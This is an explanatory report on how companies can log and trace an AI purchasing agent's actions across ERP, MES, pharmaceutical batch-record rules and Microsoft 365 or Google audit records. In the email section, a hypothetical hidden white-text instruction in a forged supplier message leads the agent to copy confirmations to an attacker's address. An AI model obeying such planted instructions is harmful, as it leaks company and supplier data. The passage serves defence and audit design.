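Changes to the system's settings also need to be logged. Suppose an administrator raises the approval threshold from 10,000 to 20,000 euros on Monday and lowers it again on Tuesday. An order for 14,000 euros that the agent placed in between complied with the settings at the time, and only a log of the settings shows that the threshold had been changed. *The Value of Table Change Logging For SAP Customizing Data*, by Onapsis, a vendor of SAP security software, recommends table change logging for this purpose. SAP (2021) turned on table change logging by default for business-critical tables with S/4HANA 2021, along with the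 audit log of the underlying HANA database.

The HANA log can't replace the change documents, because it would normally omit the actions of an agent that works through the ERP application. The application writes to the database through a technical account, and SAP recommends leaving this account out of the HANA log because the application's change log already tracks some of its changes. The HANA log would record an administrator's edit to the order made directly in the database, which may not be recorded anywhere else.

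The Security Audit Log covers events such as logins, downloads and direct access to tables. Boch (2025) explains in *Security Audit Log* that it records only what the customer activates. SecurityBridge, another security vendor, says that it is off by default. SAP has changed several defaults over the years, and an upgraded system may keep its old settings, so an administrator should check the system's current settings. Even an active log can miss a change. An SAP support note, *Is there dependency between Secure Audit Log and Change Log data*, describes emergency accounts whose activity appears in the change documents but not in the Security Audit Log, so an empty search result in the log doesn't prove that an account did nothing.

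Boch, a product manager at SAP, describes a case in which attackers had used a customer's internet-facing SAP system as an entry point for at least a year. Investigators couldn't establish whether the attackers had also reached the customer's other SAP systems, partly because the logs there were inactive. After removing the infected parts by hand, the customer later put the internet-facing system back online without knowing whether the attackers had changed anything else.

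Reads are harder to trace than changes. If the agent's reply to a supplier mentions a competitor's price, no change document will show where the price came from, because the agent only read it. SAP has a separate function for logging reads, called Read Access Logging. *RAL*, a practitioner's guide by SAP Technical Guru, says its entries include the value a user saw on the screen. An administrator has to set it up for particular fields and interfaces, and a setup for the clerks' screens won't cover an agent that reads through a programming interface. Logging every read would produce an enormous number of entries, so it makes sense to log only sensitive fields such as bank details. For most of what the agent reads, the tool responses in the agent log are the only practical record.

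| SAP record | What it covers | On by default? | Reads? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change documents | Old and new values in business objects such as orders | Yes, for standard objects | No |
| Table change logging | Field changes in critical tables, especially settings | Since S/4HANA 2021 | No |
| HANA audit log | Activity in the database | Since S/4HANA 2021 | Depends on the rules set |
| Security Audit Log | Logins, downloads and other selected events | Check the system | Some |
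| Read Access Logging | Values that users saw | No | Yes, for selected fields |

SAP runs the public cloud edition for its customers, so they also need to know what SAP's staff did in the system. Boch says customers can use an app or a programming interface to see the security-relevant activities of both their own users and SAP's staff in the Security Audit Log.

### Dynamics 365 as a comparison

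The database log in Dynamics 365 Finance, Microsoft's ERP product for larger companies, records when someone inserts, changes or deletes data, but only in the tables and fields that an administrator has selected. It doesn't record reads. Microsoft advises customers to select sparingly, since logging slows the system and takes up storage.

If nobody has selected purchase order lines for change logging, the system may store only which account last changed a line, and when. For example, if an agent moves a delivery date to 17 November and a buyer corrects the quantity an hour later, the line shows only the buyer's account, and the old date is kept only in the agent log. SAP would record both changes by default, with old and new values.

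A company can find out in an afternoon what its own system logs. In a test system, someone lets the agent change one order, tries one change that the system should refuse, and looks for both in every log. An upgrade can reset logging, so the test is worth repeating afterwards.

### How SAP's own agents appear in these records

SAP calls its own agents Joule Agents. SAP (2026) states in a June 2026 compliance brief that each agent has a unique identity and that the same audit infrastructure records the actions of agents and human users. The record includes the agent's permissions at the time of each action, blocked and permitted actions, and the delegation chain back to the user. An agent acting for a user receives only a subset of that user's permissions. SAPinsider's *Meet the Experts* reports that SAP calls this "Principal Delegation" and that some actions, such as emailing a customer,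 need a person's approval.

This would supply much of what an auditor needs to establish responsibility. However, the brief is short and general and has no sample entry. It doesn't specify which log holds the blocked attempts, whether the account in a change document is the agent's or the person's, or whether the change document includes anything like a run ID. SAP also mentions "ongoing work on agentic observability", which suggests the logging is unfinished. AI Agent Index's *Joule Agents*, an independent review from 2025, found no documentation of usage monitoring. The brief is newer, so SAP may have closed that gap. Before buying, a customer could ask SAP to export the records of one run that contains a delegated change and a blocked attempt.

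SAP's description applies only to Joule Agents. If the purchasing agent is a separate program that calls SAP through an interface, the ERP system treats it like any other technical account, and the manufacturer has to set up the agent's identity and delegation itself. SAP also says that users can reverse what a Joule Agent did. Each reversal has its own change document, and the person who makes it should note the original run so that an auditor can follow both.

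### Internal control over financial reporting

Some companies have to prove that their controls over such changes work. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to assess their internal control over financial reporting every year. These controls are the processes that give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. At larger companies, the external auditor must also give an opinion on them. If a weakness creates a reasonable possibility that a material error will get into the accounts unnoticed, management must disclose it and can't call the controls effective.

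The mid-sized manufacturer in the example falls under the Act only if it or its parent company files with the Commission. Auditors of ordinary annual accounts ask many of the same questions, but fewer tests are prescribed for them.

Moving a delivery date does not create an accounting entry, so a financial auditor will care little about most of what the purchasing agent does. The auditor will care more once the agent can change a price, a supplier's bank details or an invoice.

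The auditor looks at IT general controls, the controls over the systems themselves, before relying on any rule inside the ERP system. For example, if the system blocks every unapproved payment above 10,000 euros, the auditor can test the block on a few payments and rely on it for the rest of the year, provided that nobody could have changed or bypassed it without approval.

| Area | The usual question | The additional question for an agent |
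| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Who can enter and approve invoices? | Who can use the agent's account, and who can give it instructions? |
| Program changes | Who tested and approved the change? | Does this include changes to prompts, tools, limits and the model version? |
| New programs | What did the company test before going live? | Did it test forged emails and refused approvals? |
| Operations | Who deals with failed jobs? | Who deals with runs that end in a timeout? |

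Companies are most likely to overlook program changes. If the head of purchasing can change "ten days" to "thirty days" in the agent's instructions, she can change a control without anyone testing or approving it. The configuration hash in the agent log shows that the instructions changed, but the auditor also needs a record of the approval. A model update from the vendor can change the agent's behaviour even if the instructions stay the same. A limit that matters to the accounts therefore belongs in ordinary program code or in the ERP system, because an auditor can't test a prompt instruction a few times and assume that the model will follow it for the rest of the year.

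### When creator and approver share an account

Separation of duties means that no one party may carry out two steps that together would allow fraud, such as creating a payment and approving it. ERP systems usually enforce it through permissions. Auditors check it by comparing account names, which does not work when the steps are carried out through a shared service account.

Suppose the manufacturer extends its purchasing agent to invoices under the same service account. A clerk who has set up a fake supplier asks the agent to enter a 9,000-euro invoice from that supplier and later to approve the payment. On the same day, she enters a genuine invoice through the agent, which a manager also uses to approve it.

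| Time | Action | Account in the ERP trail | Person who asked, in the agent log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:02 | Enters invoice A | Purchasing service account | Clerk 12 |
| 10:24 | Approves payment A | Purchasing service account | Clerk 12 |
| 11:05 | Enters invoice B | Purchasing service account | Clerk 12 |
| 11:31 | Approves payment B | Purchasing service account | Manager 03 |

The two payments look identical in the ERP trail. A report that compares creators with approvers will flag both, along with every other payment the agent has handled. It will flag neither if the company has excluded technical accounts from the report. A report on conflicting permissions will list the service account, which someone probably approved as an exception when the agent went live, but not the clerk, whose own account has neither permission.

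The auditor can identify the fraud from the agent log if it records the person behind each request. She then relies on the log for a financial control, so she has to find out who could have edited it. She should also draw her sample of payments from the ERP system, because a sample drawn from the agent log would miss any payment that has no entry there.

It is better for the manager to approve the payment in the ERP system under his own login, so that the native audit trail records his name. Separate accounts for the agents that enter and approve payments provide little separation of duties if the same clerk can instruct both agents. Two agents that use the same model may also both accept a forged invoice.

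### Batch records and electronic signatures

Shop-floor logging rules are strictest for factories that make medicines. These factories follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules meant to ensure the quality of every batch. Each batch has a batch record, which includes the materials, equipment, process steps and measurements, and the people who carried out and checked each step. Many plants keep this record electronically in the MES. An electronic signature then replaces a handwritten one, for example when a supervisor confirms that a step went as planned.

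In the US, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 21 CFR Part 11 (1997) applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as batch records. The EU's counterpart is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the EU GMP guide on computerised systems. EU and international inspectors published a draft revision in July 2025, which is available as *Annex 11* from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of inspection authorities.

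| | 21 CFR Part 11 | Annex 11 in force (2011) | Draft Annex 11 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope of the audit trail | Operator entries and actions that create, modify or delete records | GMP-relevant changes and deletions, depending on a risk assessment | All manual user interactions |
| Earlier values | A change must not obscure them | Printouts for batch release can show whether data changed after entry | Old and new value |
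| Reason for a change | Not required | Required for changes and deletions | The system prompts for a reason and stores it |
| Review | The FDA can inspect and copy the trail | Regular | Before batch release, unless the company can justify a later date |
| Switching the trail off | The trail must be secure | No specific rule | Only by an administrator outside production, and the trail records it |

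Industry advice sometimes goes further than the regulation. Pharmaceutical Guidelines' *Audit Trail Requirements in Pharmaceuticals* (2014), for instance, includes failed logins and the reason for a change in an audit trail. A plant that sells in both the US and the EU already has to record the reason for a change.

None of these texts mentions agents. *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, argues that existing US and EU rules are flexible enough to cover AI, and that a company has to justify and defend its use of AI as it would any other control. In several places, though, the wording of the rules assumes a human user.

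The audit trail in the draft Annex 11 must be meant to cover an agent's changes, because the glossary defines an audit trail as a record that lets someone reconstruct how another record was created, changed or deleted, with no exception for software. Read literally, though, the requirement to log "manual user interactions" could leave those changes out, since they are hardly manual. The draft also treats any shared account that can change data as a violation of data integrity. It leaves open whether an agent counts as a user, but a plant whose agents all share one service account should expect an inspector to object.

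The reason a model generates for a change may not be the real one. The agent's software could instead fill the reason field with facts, such as the supplier's message ID, the rule that allowed the change and the run ID.

Only people should sign records. Part 11 requires each electronic signature to belong to one individual, and the signed record must show that person's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The EU annex in force allows only a Qualified Person, the expert who certifies each batch, to release it. The draft annex would require everyone to re-authenticate fully before signing. An agent can collect the documents and list the deviations for a supervisor, but if it signs with her password, the batch record will falsely show that she checked the step.

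### The revision of Annex 11 and the new Annex 22

Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S revised Annex 11 together with the chapter on documentation and added a new Annex 22 on AI, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. In April 2026, *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reported that the inspectors had finished reviewing the comments on Annex 22. They had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but expected to finish reviewing them over the summer.

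EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) targets the fourth quarter of 2026 for giving the Commission the final texts of all three. That date could slip, and publication comes after it. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* confirms that Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026. The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until the Commission publishes a revision. The draft is still useful when a plant specifies a new MES, since the system will probably outlast the current rules.

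The PIC/S draft of Annex 22 covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts static models that always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". If they are used in less critical work, qualified people have to check that the output is suitable. The draft would therefore rule out an agent that changes a recipe, but might allow one that reschedules production. The distinction isn't always clear, because rescheduling can also leave half-finished material waiting longer than permitted.

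The ban may be dropped. Paris reports that many respondents wanted risk-based rules instead of a prohibition of particular technologies. The EMA planned a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* describes the agency as reassessing the question. A manufacturer that plans to use an agent for critical steps is therefore relying on a text that nobody outside the drafting group has seen.

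Human review needs good records as well. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, advised a company whose AI tool classified quality deviations by risk. People approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. He noticed that one site never had a high-risk deviation only after he compared several months of results by site. The developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. Reviewers can find such a pattern only if the log records the site, model version and result for every case in sortable fields. The Annex 11 draft likewise requires a searchable and sortable electronic copy of the audit trail.

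Veterinary medicines already have stricter rules. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that binding regulations replaced guidance on 16 July 2026 and include an annex on computerised systems and data integrity.

### Plants without such rules

Neither Part 11 nor Annex 11 applies to a factory that makes pumps for waterworks. Its customers may require traceability by contract, and a certified quality system needs controlled records, but there may be no rule requiring its MES to keep a production order's old start date. Some systems will store only the current start date and the account that set it.

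In many plants, the ERP system sends production orders to the MES. If the agent changes an order's start date in the ERP system, an interface program passes the change to the MES, and the MES audit trail records it under that program's account. A plant manager who wants to know why the date changed has to search the ERP system first.

An unregulated plant can adopt just a few of the pharmaceutical requirements. Storing old and new values, giving each agent its own account and preventing users from switching off the audit trail cost fairly little if the MES supports them. Validating the whole system and reviewing the audit trail before every batch ships would be excessive for most pumps.

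### Joining the three records

Assume that the ERP system and the MES both keep old and new values. The example run then leaves these four entries, again with invented details:

| Record | Fields that connect it | Time | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent log, step 9 | Run R-20261006-0147; purchase order 4500017; ERP change 991203 | 08:14:27 UTC | Delivery date from 10 to 17 November |
| ERP change document | ERP change 991203; purchase order 4500017 | 10:14:27 local | Delivery date from 10 to 17 November |
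| Agent log, step 16 | Run R-20261006-0147; production order 7781; MES entry 55871 | 08:14:35 UTC | Start date from 12 to 18 November |
| MES entry | MES entry 55871; production order 7781 | 10:14:35 local | Start date from 12 to 18 November |

A quality auditor asks why production order 7781 moved. She finds entry 55871 in the MES, looks it up in the agent log and gets the run ID. She uses the run ID to find the other events of the run, including the supplier's email and the change to the purchase order. She can then use the change number to confirm in the ERP system that the new delivery date took effect. The times match only after she converts them, a step that is easy to forget when one system stores local time.

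The ERP system and the MES don't store the run ID in this example, but their records can still be linked to the run because the agent log holds their numbers. The link fails if the agent log lacks those numbers, which can happen when an ERP interface confirms a change without returning a change number or when a request times out. It also fails if the company deleted the agent log before the ERP records, which leaves the auditor with only the moved order and an account name.

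Without these numbers, she has to match by account, order and time. This works for most orders but fails when several changes to one order come close together. Suppose a genuine email and a forged one arrive within a second of each other, and both give 17 November as the new date. Two runs send the same change, and both connections drop before the ERP system replies. Each run then reads the order, finds 17 November and reports success. The ERP system has only one change document, because the date was already 17 November when the second request arrived, so nobody can tell which email changed the date.

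### A reference field or a gateway

One remedy is to store the run ID in the ERP transaction. The agent's software, not the model, writes it into a reference field on the order together with the new date. If the ERP system logs changes to that field, change 991203 has one line for the date and one for the run ID. In the case of the two emails, the auditor could then see which run made the change. Theft of the service account also becomes easier to spot, because if a change under that account has no valid run ID, either it didn't come from the agent or the agent's software is faulty.

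A reference field on the order holds only the latest value, so without change logging the next run overwrites the previous run's ID. The value should include the step number as well as the run ID, because a change document lists only the fields that changed. If one run changed the same order twice, the run ID alone would stay the same and be missing from the second document. Standard reference fields can be as short as twelve characters, while the run ID in the example has fifteen, so the company may need a shorter ID or a custom field. It should also check whether the field appears on the printed order sent to the supplier.

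The other remedy is a gateway, a program between the agent and the company's systems that records every request and reply. For a change to an order, it records the run ID and the request, reads the order, forwards the change, stores the reply and reads the order again. This also works with an old MES that the company won't risk modifying. The gateway can also record reads and blocked attempts, which never produce a change document. If it handles requests for the same order one at a time and reads the order after each, its records can usually show which of the two emails changed the date.

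A gateway records only the calls that go through it. The company therefore has to keep the ERP and MES passwords in the gateway, where the agent can't access them, and make both systems reject logins to those accounts from anywhere else. If the gateway fails, the agent stops. The ERP trail still contains no run ID, so an auditor who has lost the gateway's records must again match entries by time.

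The example company could sensibly combine a reference field in the ERP system with a gateway in front of the MES. In a medicine factory, both count as changes to a computerised system, and the company has to assess and document them. If it changes the MES after validation, it may have to test parts of the system again, so the run ID belongs in the original specification.

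## Logging in email and office systems

The purchasing agent's run begins with an email from outside the company and ends with a reply to the supplier. Anyone can write to the purchasing mailbox, whereas only accounts that the company has created can write to its ERP system. Once the supplier has read the reply, a buyer can't take it back the way she could restore a changed delivery date an hour later.

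An email is often a business record as well. The ERP trail describes a change to an order, but the emailed reply to the supplier is itself the confirmation of the new date. The law may require the company to keep that email for years, while data-protection law limits what the company may do with employees' email.

### Linking an action to the messages read

The trigger field in the agent log identifies the email that started the run, which isn't always the email that mattered. Suppose the agent searches the mailbox for earlier correspondence before it acts, and opens two older messages. An attacker sent one of them a week ago in the supplier's name. It contains a line in white text on a white background, which asks for a copy of every order confirmation at a new address. The agent complies:

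| Step | Event | Messages given to the model so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Reads the supplier's new email, M1 | M1 |
| 4 | Searches the mailbox and opens two older messages, M2 and M3 | M1, M2, M3 |
| 9 | Changes the purchase order | M1, M2, M3 |
| 16 | Moves the production order | M1, M2, M3 |
| 22 | Sends the reply, M4, to the supplier and to a second address | M1, M2, M3 |

An investigator who follows the trigger field finds M1, which is genuine and harmless. The last column leads her to M3. That column is cumulative because a message from step 4 stays in the conversation and can still affect step 22. The list narrows her search from a whole mailbox to three messages, but it doesn't prove that M3 caused the second address.

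Mail tools often give the model more than the messages it opens. A search may return the sender, subject and first lines of fifty messages, and any of those lines could contain an instruction. Replies usually quote the messages before them, and attachments have their own text. The software should therefore log the ID of every message in a search result, marked "preview only" if the agent didn't open it, and a separate hash for each attachment.

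Software can log an email by its mailbox item ID or by the ID in its message header. In Exchange, Microsoft's email system, the item ID normally changes when someone moves the message to another folder. The header ID stays the same, but it comes from the sender's side, and an attacker could reuse an old one. Logging both IDs, together with a hash of the preserved copy, avoids confusion later about which message a log entry refers to.

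The investigator should also be able to go from M3 to every other run in which the model received it. This search is faster if message IDs have their own field than if she has to look for them in the text of tool responses. It is harder if the agent keeps notes between runs, because M3 could influence an order months later through a note. Each note therefore needs to list the messages it came from.

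### The Copilot audit record

Microsoft 365, which combines Exchange with Word, Teams and other office programs, shows how much of this link a commercial product records by itself. It has a unified audit log, which administrators search in a product called Purview. When someone uses Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, or an agent built with its Copilot Studio tool, the log receives a record of the interaction. Microsoft describes these fields, among others:

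| Field | What it holds | Use in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AccessedResources | The ID and type of each file or email, the kind of access, whether it succeeded, and any policy that restricted it | Lists M1, M2 and M3 |
| XPIADetected, within AccessedResources | Whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in that file or email | Could single out M3 |
| AgentId and AgentName | The agent's identifier, often with its type, and its readable name | Distinguishes the purchasing agent from others |
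| AgentVersion | The version of the agent | Shows whether the agent changed between two runs |
| ModelTransparencyDetails | The model's name, version and provider | Identifies the model behind the action |
| Messages | An ID for each prompt and response, and whether Microsoft detected an attempt to talk the model out of its rules | Leads to the text, which is elsewhere |

XPIA stands for "cross prompt injection attack". The flag applies to a single resource rather than the whole interaction, so an investigator can tell which of several emails was flagged. A missing or negative flag is only weak evidence that a resource was safe, since it shows only that Microsoft's detector found nothing. *Control 3.1*, a third-party guide to Copilot logging for financial firms, wrongly describes XPIA in one table as the detection of interactions between plugins or agents, though it uses the correct meaning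 further down. A security team that relied on the table could mistake an attack for normal communication between agents.

The model fields may be blank more often than the table suggests. According to *Control 1.7*, a companion guide, Microsoft 365 Copilot fills in only the model's provider, and the model's name and version appear only for some agents built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft does not mention this limit in its description of the fields. An administrator can check by opening a few records.

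It is less clear whether the purchasing agent would produce these records. Microsoft describes them as logs of user interactions, but this agent starts when an email arrives, without anyone typing a prompt. *Control 3.1* lists separate operations for agents, including "AIInvokeAgent" when an agent starts and "AIExecuteTool" when it uses a tool. A company can check by triggering one run by email and seeing which of these appear. If the agent runs on other software and only reads the mailbox through a programming interface, there may be no Copilot record, and the mailbox's own audit trail becomes the main native evidence.

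Microsoft (2025) announced that the log would also capture when an administrator deploys, updates, blocks or removes an agent or changes agent settings, with no configuration needed. These records help an auditor find out who changed an agent's version between two runs.

Even a complete Copilot record wouldn't replace the agent log, because its fields don't include the old delivery date or a buyer's approval. The records have also had gaps. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* mentions one, since fixed by Microsoft, where details of the files Copilot had read were missing.

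### Where the text of prompts and responses is

The audit log doesn't preserve Copilot conversations, as Microsoft's davidrobbins confirms in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (2026). In Microsoft's example of the Messages field, each entry consists of an ID number and a true-or-false value that distinguishes prompts from responses. A Microsoft training page says loosely that the field shows prompts and responses, which could lead an administrator to believe otherwise.

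The text of Copilot prompts and responses is in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Neither the user nor an administrator can open the folder directly, so a compliance administrator has to search it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for finding material for lawsuits and investigations. A keyword search returns only items containing the keyword, so a search for "17 November" might find the response but not the prompt. An optional setting adds the rest of the conversation from 12 hours before and after each hit.

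Office 365 for IT Pros describes an app that archived these texts by reading the hidden folder through Graph, Microsoft's general programming interface, until Microsoft blocked that access. The app's developers can instead use a dedicated interface for AI interaction history. Any company with a similar archive should check that new texts are still being added, since the copying may have stopped unnoticed.

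By default, the text usually stays in the folder even after the user closes the chat. It can disappear if the user deletes the chat or someone requests deletion of the user's Copilot history. A retention policy prevents this, but Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* warns that it doesn't cover interactions from before it took effect, so the company should set the policy before the agent goes live.

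The policy also has to cover the right locations. In a June 2026 message, reproduced in itelio's *Data Lifecycle Management*, Microsoft acknowledged that policies had not consistently covered all Copilot apps and said it was extending them to every supported app. But Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* says that Exchange retention policies cover Copilot's responses in Outlook. Until Microsoft reconciles the two descriptions, a cautious administrator will set both the Copilot and Exchange policies and test them with a sample conversation.

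For AI applications from other vendors, Microsoft stores the text only if the company has a "collection policy" that captures content. The hidden folder belongs to a user, but no particular user runs the purchasing agent, so its text might be in the service account's mailbox, in the mailbox of the employee who set up the agent, or nowhere in Microsoft 365. The content store described earlier is safer because the company decides what goes into it.

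Copilot saves short notes about a user, called "memories", for use in later conversations. According to davidrobbins, retention policies and legal holds don't apply to these memories, and deleting a conversation doesn't delete any memory saved from it. A user could therefore delete evidence during an investigation, including a memory that had influenced Copilot for months.

### Mailbox auditing

Exchange keeps its own record of actions in each mailbox, whether a person, an agent or an intruder performs them. Microsoft turns mailbox auditing on by default and sorts actions by who performed them: the mailbox's owner, a delegate with permission to use it, or an administrator. An application that impersonates a user counts as an administrator, so an investigator who filters for delegates may miss its actions.

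The most important event for tracing the agent's input is "MailItemsAccessed", which Exchange logs when a program or person accesses mail. *Control 3.1* says the cheaper E3 licence doesn't include this event, but Microsoft's list of mailbox actions shows it as logged by default for all three groups, without that restriction. Microsoft's audit overview says in one place that only the message's sensitivity label requires the premium version, but elsewhere it still describes records of mail access as a premium feature. The company should check whether it gets the event by having the agent read a test message and then looking for the event in the log.

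Whether Exchange records that an agent read an email also depends on the type of mailbox. Many companies would use a shared mailbox for purchasing, and Exchange audits both reading and sending there. They could also use a Microsoft 365 group mailbox, which staff would see as similar. Exchange audits a fixed list of actions in group mailboxes, including deletions and messages sent under someone else's name. The list doesn't include MailItemsAccessed, the event that records reading, and an administrator can't add it. If the supplier's email arrives in a group mailbox, Exchange won't record that the agent read it.

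An administrator can also exempt an account from mailbox auditing, so that its actions aren't logged in any mailbox. Someone may have done this years ago to a service account that filled the log with routine entries. If the purchasing agent inherits that account, it can read and send email without leaving any mailbox audit record. Administrators can check whether an account is exempt with Microsoft's Get-MailboxAuditBypassAssociation command. The "AuditEnabled" property doesn't reveal an exemption, because it always displays as true, whatever the actual setting.

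### Sending as someone and on someone's behalf

Exchange has two permissions for sending from another person's mailbox. With "Send As", the message looks as though the mailbox owner sent it. With "Send on Behalf", the recipient sees both the owner's name and the actual sender's.

| How the agent sends | What the supplier sees | Event in the mailbox audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the buyer's own login | The buyer | Send, by the buyer |
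| With its own account and Send As | The buyer | SendAs, by the agent's account |
| With its own account and Send on Behalf | The agent, on behalf of the buyer | SendOnBehalf, by the agent's account |

The first row has the same attribution problem as the ERP system, because neither the supplier nor the auditor can tell that an agent wrote the message. With Send As, the company can tell from its audit record, but the supplier sees only the buyer's name. If the company and the supplier later disagree about whether the buyer promised a date, the company needs that record to show that she didn't send the message.

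Send on Behalf is better for most messages that an agent sends unsupervised, because both copies of the email then identify the agent. This helps only if the account has a recognisable name, so that the supplier sees "Purchasing agent 01 on behalf of Purchasing" rather than "svc-mail-07 on behalf of Purchasing". An agent that only drafts replies doesn't need either permission, because the buyer sends the message herself. The agent log shows which draft she started from.

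### Microsoft's default retention periods

Most of these records expire unless someone acts to keep them. Microsoft sets the retention period based on the type of record and the licence of the account that performed the action.

| Record | Default period |
| --- | --- |
| Any audit record under a standard licence | 180 days |
| Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra records under a premium licence | One year |
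| All other records under a premium licence, including Copilot interactions | 180 days |
| Interactions with non-Microsoft AI applications, once the company has enabled logging | 180 days |

SharePoint and OneDrive store files, and Entra handles logins. "Premium" here means Microsoft's E5 licence or an equivalent add-on. Even if a company gives all its buyers E5 licences, Copilot records still last 180 days, not a year. The buyers' licences also don't extend the records of the agent's service account, which needs its own premium licence.

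With premium licences, the company can set its own policies to keep records for up to a year, or up to ten years with an additional licence per account. Microsoft sets a record's expiry date when the record enters the log, so a policy written after an incident won't extend the retention of existing records. The company's policies override the default, so a forgotten 30-day policy for mailbox activity would delete those records eleven months earlier than the default would.

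Logging for AI applications from other vendors is off until the company enables pay-as-you-go billing. Microsoft then charges for each audit record. This charge doesn't apply to agents built in Copilot Studio. *Control 3.1* presents pay-as-you-go as a way to keep records for up to ten years, at one cent per event, but Microsoft's description of this logging lists a retention period of only 180 days. A company planning a long archive would be safer getting written confirmation of the ten-year figure first.

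Companies with small and medium business licences, which may well include mid-sized manufacturers, have to turn on Microsoft's unified audit log themselves because it is off by default. Until they do, there are no records for these retention periods to apply to.

#### Records made by non-human accounts

Both guides claim that Microsoft keeps records made by non-human accounts, such as applications that sign in under their own identity, for exactly one year, and that customers can't change this. *Control 1.7* attributes the rule to Microsoft's audit overview. As of March 2026, the overview contained no such rule, and Microsoft's page on retention policies doesn't mention one. Microsoft may have added it before the guide's last check in May, but it is safer to assume 180 days until an administrator finds the rule in Microsoft's documentation.

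The sign-in records of such applications expire much sooner. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Interpreting Audit Sign-In Records for Service Principals* gives a retention period of 30 days for "service principals", the identities that applications use to sign in to Entra. The records are also awkward to find. In early 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Interpreting SignIn Audit Records for Service Principals* (2025) reported that only a test version of Microsoft's interface could filter for them. If someone stole the agent's credentials six weeks ago, an investigator may be unable to see where the thief signed in from.

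Microsoft's documentation gives conflicting retention periods for mailbox audit records. According to the page on mailbox auditing, Exchange keeps them for 90 days, and administrators can't search for older events even if they raise the limit. The retention pages give a period of at least 180 days for Exchange records. The 90 days may apply only to a copy inside the mailbox, but the mailbox auditing page doesn't specify this. Searching for an event from 100 days ago would show which period applies. According to the same page, a legal hold on the mailbox preserves the emails but doesn't keep its audit records any longer.

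### Google Workspace

Google Workspace also retains metadata and message text differently. Its admin console keeps most log events for about six months, close to Microsoft's 180 days, while its tool for tracing the delivery of individual emails works best for the last 30 days. Messages stay in Gmail until someone deletes them. Vault, Google's counterpart to eDiscovery, can preserve them after deletion if the company has the licence and has set a rule to keep them. These periods vary by log and edition, so administrators should check Google's current documentation.

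An agent often reaches Gmail through a service account that the company has authorised to act as its users. The agent's messages then come from the user's address, much as with Microsoft's Send As. Before relying on the Gmail log, the company should have the agent read one message and send another, then check whether the log identifies the application or only the user.

### The supplier reply after 30, 200 and 400 days

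Assume that the manufacturer built its purchasing agent in Copilot Studio and that the agent uses a service account, set up as an ordinary user account, to read a shared mailbox. The unified audit log is on, tests have shown that all the expected records appear, and nobody has changed the retention settings or deleted any email. After the agent has read the supplier's message and replied, an administrator could retrieve the following:

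| Record | After 30 days | After 200 days | After 400 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mailbox record of the agent reading it | Yes | Only with a premium licence | No |
| Copilot audit record | Yes | No | No |
| Text of prompts and responses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mailbox record of the agent sending the reply | Yes | Only with a premium licence | No |
| The reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
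| Sign-in of the service account | Yes | Only with a premium licence | No |

The table lists the service account's own licence. If the agent signs in as an application instead, its sign-in record is about to expire at 30 days. The two mailbox records would still exist at 200 days if the guides are right about the one-year rule, but not otherwise.

After 400 days, the administrator has both emails and probably the conversation between them, but no audit record connecting them. She can guess from the times that the reply answered the supplier's message, but she can't use the audit log to show which account sent it or whether the agent had opened M3 first. By then, anyone with access to the mailbox could also have deleted the two emails, since no retention policy protects them.

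The Copilot record of the run on 6 October 2026 expires around 4 April 2027, when auditors may still be reviewing the 2026 accounts. A company can copy audit records to its own storage through Microsoft's Office 365 Management Activity API. A daily export would preserve the records of reading and sending, and the message IDs in the agent log would connect them to the order and the production date. The export doesn't include the emails or the conversation, so the content store still needs copies of both.

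## Protecting the log and testing that it is complete

If somebody altered an entry before the daily export, or the software never wrote it, the exported copy has the same fault. A log has integrity if nobody has changed or removed entries since the software wrote them. It is complete if the software wrote an entry for every relevant event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats these as separate conditions, because signatures and similar protections cover only the entries that exist.

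### Where to capture events

When the purchasing agent changes an order, its software sends the request to the ERP system, ideally through a gateway. The software, the gateway and the ERP system can each record the request.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's software | Everything the model received, its stated reasoning, the call it requested | Anything the software fails to report |
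| A gateway between agent and tools | Every call and reply that passes through, including blocked attempts | Calls that take another route, and why the model made them |
| The target system | Changes that took effect, whichever program made them | Blocked attempts, most reads, and the email behind the change |

The gateway is the best place for the main log of actions, because it receives each call before the tool runs and doesn't depend on the agent to report it. It should write one entry before it forwards a change and another when the reply arrives. If it crashes in between, the first entry shows that a change may have gone out. If it can't write the first entry, perhaps because the disk is full, it should block the change.

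A company can also record the traffic between the agent's software and the model. *Hearsay* (2026) proposes this because the software always has to call the model, so a separate process at that point can log every request and reply. However, when examiners used such a record to assess a run, they mostly cited the agent's own words. The record proves that the model produced those words, but not that they are true.

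### Why the agent must not have write access

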